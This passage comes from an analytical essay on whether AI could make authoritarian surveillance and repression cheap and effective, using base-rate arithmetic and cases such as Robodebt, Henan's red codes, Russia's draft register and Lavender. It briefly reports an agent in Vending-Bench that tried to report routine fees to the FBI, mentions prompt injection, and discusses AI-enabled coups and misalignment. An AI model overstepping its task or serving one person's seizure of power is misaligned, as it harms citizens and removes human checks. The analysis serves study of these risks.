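The $31.5 billion covers only reading the pictures, because the ten cents is a price for input. Companies usually charge more for the text a model writes. If the model wrote 50 tokens of notes about each frame, at four times the input price, the bill would rise by a fifth.

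A government would also need access to the footage. Shops, landlords and householders own many of the cameras, so it would need their consent, a legal power or a way of breaking into them. At 100 kilobytes a frame, the cameras would have to send about 86 million gigabytes a day, and sharper pictures would need more.

Getting enough chips is a further difficulty. The cameras would produce 10 billion tokens every second. Today's price per token is what companies charge ordinary customers, and it might not apply to a buyer who needed that much computing power at once.

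Finally, to identify a man in a picture, the state needs facial recognition, a collection of identity photographs and a view of his face. At one frame every ten seconds, someone walking past at an ordinary pace covers about 14 metres between frames and may not appear in any of them. Following a person from camera to camera takes another stage of processing, and the estimate doesn't include its cost.

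Text costs far less to screen than video and often comes with a name or an account attached. Suppose a state has a million tokens of messages a year from each of its 10 million people, or about 2,000 words per person per day. At ten cents per million tokens, a model could read a year's messages for $1 million. In March 2023, when GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens by Epoch AI's figures, this would have cost $375 million. A government that already holds the messages can afford to have a model read them, whichever price study is right.

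### Why rare targets are hard to find

Now suppose that 1,000 of those 10 million people are organising against the government. The base rate, or the share of the population that has the trait the system screens for, is one in 10,000. Suppose also that the ruler's system correctly classifies 99 percent of opponents and 99 percent of everyone else. This is a generous assumption, because political loyalty is much harder to verify than a face.

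The system finds 990 of the 1,000 opponents. It also wrongly flags 99,990 of the other 9,999,000 people, or 1 percent. The ruler receives a list of 100,980 people, about 1 percent of whom are opponents.

The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of opponents the system catches and f is the share of other people it wrongly flags. When b is tiny, the result depends mostly on how f compares with b. For half the flags to be correct in this example, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 people who aren't opponents.

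Anastasopoulos and Lian use a harder case, in which ten people out of a million are real threats. With 99 percent accuracy, only about one in a thousand of the people flagged would be a real threat. They conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic and that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach".

A list can be useful even though they are right that it won't be perfect. In the example of 10 million people, the system narrows the search to about 101,000 people and misses only ten opponents. An officer who picks a name from the list is about a hundred times more likely to find an opponent than one who picks a citizen at random.

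Checking the names takes the most work. If each name took an officer one day, the list would occupy about 460 officers for a year. The Stasi, with its roughly 12,800 officers on political cases, could have checked the list in eight working days, but a ruler who has replaced such officers with software would lack the staff to do so.

### Does a second look help?

Software could also do the checking. Suppose the ruler puts everyone on the list through a second check, which is also 99 percent accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. That leaves 980 opponents and about 1,000 other people, so about half the remaining names are correct. A third such check would leave 970 opponents and ten others.

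| Checks | Opponents still flagged | Others still flagged | Flags that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 990 | 99,990 | 1 |
| Two, independent | 980 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Three, independent | 970 | 10 | 99 |
| Two or more, with identical mistakes | 990 | 99,990 | 1 |
| Three, with a tenth of false positives common to all | 970 | 10,008 | 9 |

Once a cheap model has narrowed down the files, a state can afford to have an expensive one read those that remain. Sending 100,980 files of a million tokens each to a much better model, at $10 per million tokens, would cost about $1 million. Narrowing them down first matters because the cost of running the most capable models has been rising by 3 to 18 times a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

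The gain from repeated checks depends on their mistakes being independent. If the first check flags a man because it misreads his sarcasm, and the second misreads it the same way, he stays on the list. If every check makes identical mistakes, a hundred checks are no more accurate than one. The last row of the table shows a milder case, in which every check repeats the same tenth of the original false positives. Those 9,999 people never leave the list, so more than 90 percent of the flags are still wrong after three rounds.

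Running the same model again on the same file is a poor second check because it is likely to repeat its mistake. Another company's model may do better, but it may have trained on much of the same text and learned to misread the same dialect. New evidence is probably the best remedy. An innocent man whose jokes look seditious is unlikely to spend his evenings at an organiser's flat, so his phone's location can clear him.

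Cheap repeated review is therefore a good answer to the base-rate problem, up to a limit set by the mistakes that the checks share. The ruler can't easily measure that limit, because he would need a large set of people whose loyalties he already knew, and he may never discover the opponents whom every check misses.

### The calibration dilemma

Most such systems give each person a score, and someone has to set the threshold for flagging people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a higher threshold cuts the false positives in the example from 99,990 to 1,000 but catches only 500 of the 1,000 opponents. A third of the people flagged would be opponents, but the other 500 opponents would go undetected.

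Anastasopoulos and Lian describe this choice of threshold as a calibration dilemma and argue that either setting causes political problems. A low threshold creates grievances among innocent people and overwhelms the police with alerts. A high one gives the ruler a false sense of safety. Human review of every alert reduces errors, but the alerts pile up and the system loses the speed that made it attractive.

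People do make these adjustments in practice. Law describes the research group InterSecLab's analysis of leaked material on surveillance technology that China exports. The software flags users or traffic as suspicious, and human analysts then review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do.

Anastasopoulos and Lian predict "threshold whiplash", in which regimes swing between the two settings, tightening around sensitive moments and then abruptly loosening. Their main example is the end of China's zero-Covid policy, under which local officials had enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years. In November 2022 crowds in several cities protested with blank sheets of paper, which signalled dissent without any forbidden words. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began. The authorities also detained or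 pressured some of the protesters and suppressed public discussion of what had happened.

The White Paper protests are good evidence that heavy surveillance doesn't always prevent a mass movement. The anti-lockdown movement had grown for months despite extensive online censorship, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*.

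They are weaker evidence for whiplash in political surveillance. The rules the government relaxed were about infection, though officials sometimes abused the health codes that enforced them. Economic and administrative strain also contributed to the change. The government did not start tolerating more dissent, and its treatment of the protesters suggests it tolerated less. Any system that scores people faces this dilemma, but one episode can't establish that regimes will swing from one extreme to the other.

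### What people hide

The calculations so far rest on the assumption that a person's file reveals something about their loyalties. When honesty is dangerous, people express loyalty in public and keep their grievances to themselves, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. This makes both the data that engineers use to train a system and the files that the system reads less reliable.

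The political scientist Eddie Yang describes an "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. The more a government represses its citizens, the less useful information their words contain, and the worse an AI trained on those words performs. He tested this on censorship in China.

The political scientist Henry Farrell describes Yang's experiment in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and scored them with a model that an unnamed Chinese social media company had built to detect political sensitivity. This let him approximate real censors' methods and study how censorship affected the accuracy of those methods.

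The more censorship and repression there had been, the less accurate the system was. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, accuracy fell further during crises, because people then reveal what they really think. A ruler needs the system most at such times, when people begin saying things they had never dared to post. More data of the same kind hardly helped, but adding posts by Chinese-speaking users of Twitter, which the Chinese government doesn't censor, improved the results significantly.

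That last result weakens the sceptics' case. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, points out that autocracies can collect subversive material from free countries and use it to improve their censorship at home. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, describe a flow in both directions, with censored text also entering AI that companies build in democracies. Law doubts that the imported data helps as much, because the coded language people use on Weibo often differs from what they write on Western platforms. He says that simulations have found the imported data doesn't make up for the bias. Both accounts could be true, because the data could improve censorship a lot without fully correcting the bias.

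This problem is probably smaller for language models than for the system in Yang's experiment, because their training text comes from many countries. But it still affects them. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, as Yang notes, so most writing in Chinese comes from people under censorship. He reports that when ChatGPT was asked why Mao Zedong was a great leader, its answer contained more praise in Chinese than in English.

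Better training helps much less when a person's file doesn't show what he thinks. Training a model on more posts from Taiwan or California won't reveal what an engineer in Wuhan thinks of the party if he keeps his views to himself. If he has written nothing but polite approval for ten years, a model can either classify him as loyal or flag everyone who writes politely. Repeated review doesn't help much either, because every check relies on the same insincere posts. This seems to me the sceptics' most durable point, though a state that also records whom he meets and where he goes has more evidence than his words.

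Yang's experiment was also about posts, but a controller may care more about people. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, used several real datasets to test a censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company. They compared its decisions with those of human-led censorship, tested how well it handled disguised keywords, and found a notable gap between the software and the humans. But they concluded that the system was mainly useful for profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, for which it doesn't need to match a human censor on every post. Random mistakes about single posts tend to cancel out over a person's whole history, but deliberate pretence doesn't, because the same person keeps it up every day.

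Censors can also catch up quickly once they know what to look for. In September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion jumped on Chinese platforms, and then the authorities suppressed it. Law recounts one user's report that a joke about immortality, sent privately to a colleague on WeChat, never arrived. This is thin evidence, but it fits a pattern in which new forms of expression, such as the blank sheets of paper, work only briefly before censors learn to recognize them.

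### Finding people who have already acted

A ruler who doesn't know what people are thinking can wait for them to act. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can strengthen authoritarian rule when the state already has a suspect and wants to confirm who or where that person is. They distinguish this from picking out "risky" citizens among millions who have given no grounds for suspicion.

For example, a square might contain 10,000 people, 6,000 of them protesters and the rest shoppers and passers-by. A system with the same 99 percent accuracy would correctly flag 5,940 protesters and wrongly flag 40 other people, so more than 99 percent of its flags would be right. The flags are more reliable, even though the software is unchanged, because the protesters have identified themselves by coming to the square, which raises the base rate from one in 10,000 to six in ten.

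The same reasoning applies to people who signed a petition, gave money to a banned group or exchanged messages with a known organiser. Each of these facts reduces the number of people the model has to judge. A ruler can then start with a few known opponents, move on to their contacts, and use the expensive checks on a few thousand people instead of the whole country.

This is a strong reply to the base-rate argument, but it applies to a system that mostly finds people after they have taken a risk. Such a system gives a ruler little warning of a movement that has no known members yet, though it can still make that movement's second protest much harder to organise than its first.

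### Does a ruler need to be right?

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that part of AI's power over people is a "panopticon bluff". A government that persuades citizens its software sees everything can get them to censor themselves, whether or not the software works. The name comes from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a round prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could see into any cell and the prisoners never knew when he was looking.

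The bluff has a drawback for the ruler, because frightened people hide their grievances from him too. Farrell cites East Germany in 1989 and Tunisia before the Arab Spring as cases where a regime's crisis came as a surprise because people had hidden their anger. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that fear can turn to anger once people see the system fail, as when Iranian women kept defying the dress code in front of street cameras. Fear may last longer than they expect, though, because people can know that a system makes mistakes and still not want to be caught by it.

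A ruler who governs by fear may not mind false positives, which would weaken the whole argument about accuracy. The leaked Xinjiang figures, if genuine, support this, because most of the people flagged that week went to camps and the bulletin listed nobody as cleared.

Anastasopoulos and Lian answer that false positives teach citizens that obedience won't keep them safe. But at 99 percent accuracy, if the state punished everyone the system flagged, an opponent would face a 99 percent chance of punishment and an obedient citizen a 1 percent chance. Obeying would still be much safer, even though 99 percent of the people punished were innocent. Deterrence depends on the difference between those two risks, so it would collapse only if the system were so inaccurate that the two were nearly equal.

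Resentment is a more serious problem for the ruler. If each of the 99,990 innocent people had 20 close friends and relatives, up to 2 million people, a fifth of the country, would know someone the state had wrongly punished. If the system made fresh mistakes every year, it would punish almost one innocent person in ten within a decade. If it repeated the same mistakes, it would keep punishing the same people, perhaps because of how they speak or pray, which a ruler might prefer. In Xinjiang the Chinese government directed its system mainly at Turkic Muslims, a small minority nationally, and most other citizens had little reason to fear it.

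A ruler can therefore tolerate errors more easily when the targets are an isolated minority than when they are the public whose cooperation he needs. How much error he can tolerate also depends on what happens to the people on the list. He would need camps and guards for 1 percent of the population to intern all 100,980 of them, but he might only need to change a database to stop them buying train tickets.

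## Which actions against a person can be automated?

Administrative action is much easier to automate than physical enforcement because the state doesn't have to reach the person. Where people need a valid database entry to board a train, drive a car or receive a benefit, the state can punish someone by changing the entry. The person is turned away later, at a ticket gate or a bank counter, by someone who may know nothing about the case. To arrest the same person, the state has to send people to find him and guard him for as long as he is held, and each additional arrest takes about as much work as the first.

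Governments automated many administrative actions before language models could help. China, Australia, Russia and the United States have all automated such actions since 2015, and only American officials reportedly used AI to look for targets.

### Red codes in Henan

In April 2022 four rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan shut their online services, and customers couldn't withdraw their savings. In June many of them set out for the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. At the time, China used a phone app that showed each resident's supposed risk of Covid infection as a green, yellow or red code. People with a red code couldn't enter public places or use public transport. The depositors' codes turned red, although they said they had followed the epidemic rules.

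China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports the findings of the city's investigators. Two officials decided to give the depositors red codes and asked three other people to do it, including a deputy manager at the city's data company. The five turned 1,317 customers' codes red, and 871 of those customers were outside Henan. The officials didn't need AI to find them, because a list of account holders was enough. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* points out that the investigators didn't explain how the officials had got the banks' customer details. One depositor told Sixth Tone that the codes of four relatives registered in her household had also turned red.

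Her family's codes went green again the same day, after heavy media coverage. The authorities dismissed one of the two officials who had made the decision, demoted the other and gave three other people demerits. In July some depositors' codes turned red again, which the Henan authorities blamed on a change of computer systems, according to Global Times' *Authority in C.China Henan cites 'switch of systems'*.

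The red codes didn't stop the protest for long. On 10 July hundreds of depositors gathered at a branch of the central bank in Zhengzhou, as Macau Daily Times (2022) reported. Radio Free Asia's *Police fire warning shots, beat Henan rural bank protesters amid withdrawal freeze* (2022) describes footage of men in white T-shirts beating people and hundreds of detained protesters boarding dozens of buses. By 12 July the authorities had promised to repay some customers, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China banks to repay some customers after mass protests* (2022). The authorities needed many people to act against the protesters in July, whereas five people with access to a database had been enough to keep depositors away in June.

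### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2020, reclaimed welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age, a magazine for Australian computing professionals, the software divided a person's yearly income by 26, compared the result with each fortnightly report, and raised a debt if the two didn't match.

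Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then lost her job and went on benefits. For the rest of the year she truthfully reported no income. Averaging her income over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

When the government had used averages before, compliance officers spoke to the recipient, examined the file and could ask the employer for information. Self-Employed Australia quotes the later public inquiry's explanation that, under Robodebt, recipients received an income figure and had to disprove it, or the system would automatically raise a debt against them. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry by the financial regulator APRA, notes that the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some recipients needed evidence that was years old.

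Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, estimates that the government claimed A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts from about 433,000 people. The government pursued roughly 381,000 of these people, often through private debt collectors, and collected almost A$752 million from them.

The inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that the scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. But the government kept raising debts based only on averages until November 2019. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year, and in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging. The New Daily (2023) puts the settlement at A$1.2 billion. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor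 legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system" and that a human should have been in the loop. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, public servants, legal experts and victims repeatedly raised concerns, but ministers dismissed or ignored them. Automation had removed the officers who might have caught a mistake in a particular file, and the people who objected to the whole scheme had no power to stop it.

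### Russia's draft register

Russia has built a system that applies several sanctions from one record. In 2022 a man who ignored a mobilisation summons risked at most a fine of 3,000 roubles, according to Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense’* (2026). A law of April 2023 created "temporary measures" to make people come to the draft office, and the government built an electronic register to apply them. The register takes in data from sources including educational institutions and the interior ministry, according to *Electronic military register* by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA).

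In Russia, a man liable for conscription may not leave the country from the day the draft office posts his summons in the register. Even a notice asking him to update his personal details triggers the ban, according to Meduza's *Russia has shifted to a year-round conscription system* (2026). If he still hasn't appeared 20 days after the date in the summons, he can lose the right to drive, register a car, complete a property sale, start a business or take out a loan.

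A military lawyer explains the procedure in Klerk.ru's *Ограничения за неявку по повестке* ("Restrictions for failing to answer a summons"). Software generates the exit ban, the local military commissar signs it electronically, and the system passes it to the border service. The later measures go to the traffic police, the property registry, the tax service and banks. All of this follows hand-written rules, and a person still has to sign, though the procedure doesn't show whether he looks at the case first.

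For a long time much of this was not enforced. A lawyer quoted in Meduza's *Russia’s conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025) said that most people with a summons could still leave the country at the end of 2025, and that nobody had spelled out how the other bans were supposed to take effect. One man whose notice said he was under restrictions kept taking out loans. Enforcement became firmer in March 2026, when lawyers began to hear from more people who couldn't get a driving licence or transfer property. The first known case of a conscript under five of the six later restrictions at once also came that month, according to The Insider's *Федеральная нотариальная палата РФ разослала регионам письмо об ограничениях* (2026), a report on a letter to Russian notaries about the restrictions.

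Russia still enforces its exit ban unevenly. Between 18 and 31 August 2026, 73 conscripts who had tried to leave contacted a Russian rights project, and border officers had stopped 23 of them, according to UNN's *In Russia, reservists have begun facing restrictions on leaving the country* (2026). These figures can't give a national rate because they cover only people who contacted the project. The same report describes a 24-year-old reservist who had answered his summons in November 2025 but was listed in the register as having failed to appear. He found out about his travel ban at passport control.

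Errors like his are accidental, but officials may also be able to exempt men on purpose. Meduza describes an investigation, based on a hack of the register's developer, that found someone with access could quietly delete a man's record and cancel his summonses. A ruler who automates the draft this way has fewer local officers to worry about, but has to worry more about whoever can edit the database.

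Private citizens have started to do some of the enforcing. At least 15 estate agencies now ask clients for an extract from the register, because a restriction on either party can block a sale, according to UA.News' *Russian real estate agents have begun demanding extracts from the summons registry* (2026). The agents do this to protect their own business, and the government doesn't pay them and may not have asked them to check.

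### Visa revocations in the United States

In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department was starting a programme called "Catch and Revoke". AI would help the department review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support for Hamas, the Palestinian armed group. Losing a visa can expose a student to deportation. Later that month the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said he had revoked perhaps more than 300 visas.

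The government hasn't said how many of those names came from AI. Testimony in a lawsuit brought by university teachers suggests that people did much of the work. A Department of Homeland Security official testified in July 2025 that analysts had reviewed more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that lists critics of Israel. The analysts wrote 100 to 200 reports on individual protesters and sent them to the State Department. In September 2025 the judge ruled that the government had violated the free-speech rights of non-citizens by targeting them for their political views.

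A larger operation that spring used ordinary name matching. Immigration officials ran about 1.3 million foreign students through a police database and got about 6,400 matches. The database includes people who were arrested but never convicted. Officials then began to cancel students' records in SEVIS, the electronic system that shows whether a student is in the country lawfully. The Associated Press reported that one official received a spreadsheet of 734 students and replied within a day, "Please terminate all in SEVIS." A judge said the speed suggested that nobody had reviewed the students individually. Students sued across the country, and the government restored the records in late April.

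| Case | Trigger | How the state picked people | Who approved | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henan | An account at one of four banks | A list of customers | Two officials, for the whole group | 1,317 |
| Robodebt | A gap between averaged and reported income | Hand-written rule | Usually nobody | About 433,000 with debts |
| Russian register | A summons, then failure to appear | Hand-written rule | A military commissar, by electronic signature | No reliable total |
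| US visas, protest cases | Apparent support for Hamas | AI, reportedly, and human analysts | State Department officials | Perhaps more than 300 by late March 2025 |
| US student records | A match in a police database | Name matching | One official, for 734 students at once | Thousands |

The cases differ most in how quickly the people affected could undo the measure. Henan's depositors could photograph their red codes and send them to journalists, and the codes changed back within days. The American students had courts that could act within weeks. Robodebt's victims also lived in a democracy with independent courts, but they waited years, partly because each had received what looked like an ordinary bill.

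### What still takes officers

Police robots in 2025 mostly watched and followed people. Tokson describes robots in China that patrol public places, scan faces for wanted people and follow anyone they identify until officers arrive. Some can knock a suspect over or fire a net at him. The New York police and about a dozen other American departments use a 400-pound, cone-shaped patrol robot, and several have four-legged robots with cameras and an arm that can open doors. American police also send camera drones to emergency calls ahead of officers. After a robot nets a suspect, a person still has to free him from the net, search him and take him to a cell.

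Software has shortened the search that comes before an arrest. By 2023 Moscow had connected more than 220,000 video devices to a single data centre, according to Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026). After a rally in 2021, police used video analysis to identify a protester called Yevgeny Yesenov, but officers still had to go to his flat the next day to arrest him.

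That may be enough for a government that wants to arrest a few hundred people, but not for one facing a crowd of millions. Iran's dress-code cameras didn't keep people at home during the uprising of January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

Killing is easier to automate than arrest, because a weapon only has to reach its target. In Ukraine, a drone operator chooses the target on a screen and can then let the drone fly the last stretch by itself, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in 2025 that such guidance had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. United Nations investigators reported in 2021 that drones capable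 of attacking without a link to an operator had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya, but the investigators didn't establish that the drones had killed anyone while operating without that link.

So far, police have operated lethal robots by remote control. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with an explosive charge on a robot that an officer was steering. A ruler who wanted to use autonomous drones against his own citizens could probably adapt military ones, but he would need people to launch, repair and rearm them. Drones could also kill people much more easily than detain them, and most repression consists of threats and detention.

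### Human approval in Gaza

The most detailed account of how little a human approver might do comes from Israel's war in Gaza. The system judged people who were not Israeli citizens, and did so in wartime, so the case provides little direct evidence of what a government could do to its own voters in peacetime.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to find members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. He had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender was a classifier trained on data about known militants, and it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. According to Woodhouse's *Authoritarianism as an Operating System*, the inputs included phone records, locations and social media connections, and the military lowered the decision threshold when it ran short of targets.

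Abraham's sources said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people at its peak. After officers checked a sample and found the system right about 90 percent of the time, they could adopt its lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One source said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the system was wrong one time in ten, he would approve about 3,700 people by mistake, and he would have almost no chance of noticing any of those mistakes in so little time.

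The Israeli military rejects this account and said it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the conditions of international law and the military's own directives. Both sides say that a person approved each target, but they disagree about how much that person did. The six officers' similar descriptions are substantial evidence, but the officers were anonymous and spoke to one reporter, and outsiders can't check their account against the military's records.

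Woodhouse writes that a second system, Where's Daddy, sent out the order to bomb once a target came home. This goes further than Abraham's original reporting, in which sources said that the system alerted officers, who then arranged the strike. In either account, selecting targets was far more automated than bombing them, which needed aircraft, munitions and crews.

A rule that a human must approve every action therefore guarantees very little unless the approver has time to read the evidence and can refuse without ruining his career. The American official with 734 names may have had the authority to refuse, but he doesn't seem to have examined the cases. A controller can still use a nominal approver to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

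### What an agent would add

The administrative systems described above apply fixed measures. Everyone targeted in Henan got the same red code, and Russian law lists the same restrictions for everyone who ignores a summons. A language-model agent could choose a measure to suit the person.

Suppose a controller tells an AI agent to stop a taxi driver from organising a strike, without arresting him. The agent reads the driver's file and sees that his licence is due for renewal. It finds a regulation that would justify a refusal, drafts the letter and enters the decision in the licensing database. When he appeals, it reads the appeal and writes a reply. A month later it checks his messages, finds that he is still organising, and looks into his tax returns. Stasi officers planned such campaigns by hand, which is one reason they could run so few.

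People would also find it harder to tell that they were being targeted as a group. Henan's depositors could compare their phones and work out what they had in common. But if 200 strikers each had a different problem with a different office, they might take months to suspect a common cause.

An AI agent could also do the work that compliance officers stopped doing under Robodebt, such as reading payslips and writing to employers. That might make an honest welfare agency more accurate, but it would let a dishonest one produce a well-documented case against almost anybody.

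How well such an agent would work depends on its reliability over many steps. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete a 50-step case without error about 61 percent of the time. Agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the real figure could be higher.

τ-bench, a test that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2024, comes quite close to clerical work. An agent receives a company's written policies and access to its database, then deals with a simulated customer. It passes if the database ends up in the correct state. GPT-4o succeeded in fewer than half of the tasks. When it attempted each retail task eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of them. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had scored 98.7 percent on the telecoms part of a successor test and 82 percent on the retail part. Developers have released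 stronger models since.

An 82 percent success rate across Robodebt's 433,000 cases would mean about 78,000 failures, and a 98.7 percent rate would mean about 5,600. Unlike the simulated customers, the taxi driver has a reason to sabotage the agent, and he might put text in his appeal that the model mistakes for an instruction from its controller. Developers have reduced this problem, known as prompt injection, but have not eliminated it.

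Agents have also become better at pursuing one goal for a long time. In 2025, the company Andon Labs devised Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. In an early version, one model misread its situation and tried to report its routine daily fees to the FBI as a crime. By that November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro could run the business in a later version for a simulated year and turn $500 into about $5,500 on average. This is some evidence that an agent could pursue a case against someone for months, though selling drinks is much simpler than wearing down a person who fights back.

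Access to records may limit such a system more than the model's ability does. Russia passed its law in April 2023, and three years later other agencies were only beginning to apply the restrictions. An agent could shorten that delay by using the same screens and logins as a clerk, because ministries wouldn't have to connect their databases first. Each ministry would still have to give it access.

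The third premise already holds for administrative action wherever the state has digital records that people depend on and software with permission to change them. Language models extend this automation from fixed penalties to measures chosen for one person, with an error rate that a repressive government might well accept. For physical enforcement, the premise holds for finding people and, in war, for much of the work of choosing whom to attack, but not yet for arrest and detention, which still need officers willing to carry them out.

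## Does a ruler still need people who obey?

Even a dictator needs soldiers to supply force, civil servants to run the government and workers to produce wealth. All of these people hold a little power because they can stop cooperating. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that if AI systems loyal to one person replaced these people, their power would pass to that person. The report was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

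In one scenario, officials hurry to buy robots to replace human soldiers during a dispute with a rival state. Engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first if they conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. This could make a coup possible even if nobody was planning one when the government bought the robots. Afterwards, strikes would lose much of their force because AI could do the strikers' work, and the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped him.

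Forethought's report describes AI far beyond today's, including machines that can do all of a soldier's job. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might one day cost less than $1. Robot soldiers would be cheap at that price, but robots still can't do most of what a soldier does.

Tokson makes this argument about police forces, and some of it applies to partial automation too. A commander with a largely automated force has fewer officers to win over. The machines won't hesitate, and they won't leak evidence of abuses to a newspaper. He contrasts them with a soldier in South Korea's National Assembly in December 2024. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed the soldier's rifle, and he pulled it back and pointed it at her. She asked if he wasn't ashamed, and he backed down.

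The same reasoning applies to office work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that leaders could "wear the state like an exoskeleton" if they had a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy.

The idea of gradual disempowerment raises a similar worry, but without anyone seizing power. The argument is that states have had to treat their citizens tolerably well partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Police officers and soldiers also have families and neighbours among the people they might be told to suppress. A state that automates its security forces for ordinary reasons, such as cost or safety, loses that restraint even if no leader intended to remove it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expresses doubt that this is a separate danger, and presents it as a useful way of looking at two others: the concentration of power, and misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its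 developers didn't intend. Whether a leader intends the change matters for preventing it, because a demand for obedient machines is easier to notice than a series of purchases over twenty years that each seem sensible.

### How much do numbers matter?

Suppose a ruler's plan needs n people, each of whom refuses or leaks with probability p, and suppose they all decide independently. Then:

chance that at least one refuses or leaks = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

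If each participant independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing or leaking, the chance that at least one does is about 99.995 percent with 10,000 participants and 2 percent with 20. On these figures, a ruler who automated enough of the work to need only 20 people instead of 10,000 would almost certainly avoid a refusal or a leak.

One refusal seldom stops anything, because a commander can send a soldier who won't fire to the rear and give the order to the next man. A single leak can do more, because a secret is lost once one person tells it, but its effect depends on who can act on it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended the programme two years later. The leaked files from Xinjiang gave outsiders detailed evidence about the camps, and foreign governments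 imposed sanctions, but the party that had built the camps stayed in power.

Suppose instead that the plan fails only if a tenth of the participants refuse. In a force of 10,000, about ten people will refuse, and there is practically no chance that 1,000 will. In a force of 20, two refusals are enough to stop the plan, and that many people refuse about 0.02 percent of the time. The larger force is now more reliable, because a few refusals make no difference to it.

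Large forces do sometimes collapse, though, because people influence one another's decisions and a shocking order reaches everyone at once. Suppose that on one occasion in 50, the order is so repugnant or the crowd so large that each person's chance of refusing rises to 30 percent. On that occasion the plan will almost certainly fail, whether it needs 10,000 people or 20. The overall chance of failure is about 2 percent in both cases, so cutting the staff doesn't help the ruler.

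The ruler gains if he can choose whom to keep. Twenty people picked for their loyalty might each have only a 2 percent chance of refusing, even on the worst day. The plan's chance of failure would then fall to about 0.1 percent.

| What makes the plan fail | 10,000 participants | 20 participants |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal or leak, each person deciding independently | 99.995% | 2% |
| A tenth refuse, each person deciding independently | Practically 0% | 0.02% |
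| A tenth refuse, with an occasional shock that affects everyone | 2% | 2% |
| The same shock, but the ruler has picked the 20 for loyalty | 2% | 0.1% |

The probabilities are invented, but the comparison suggests that a small staff helps a ruler mainly because it keeps secrets and he can be selective about whom he hires.

Refusals can also spread from person to person. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people in which one will riot whatever the others do, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who needed to see one rioter now needs to see two, only the first person riots, although the two crowds are almost identical.

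The same could happen among soldiers deciding whether to lay down their weapons. A ruler who replaced only some of them with machines could then weaken this check on his power by more than the share he replaced. A machine doesn't stop because the soldier beside it has. If machines replaced half the unit, including the soldier who would have been second to refuse, the others might never see enough refusals to follow.

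### When the forces held back

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The authorities had assembled some 8,000 police, soldiers and members of the factory militias (armed units of party supporters). Three days earlier a local newspaper had printed a militia commander's threat to defend socialism "with weapon in hand". Some militia members refused to turn out, but most of the force was in place.

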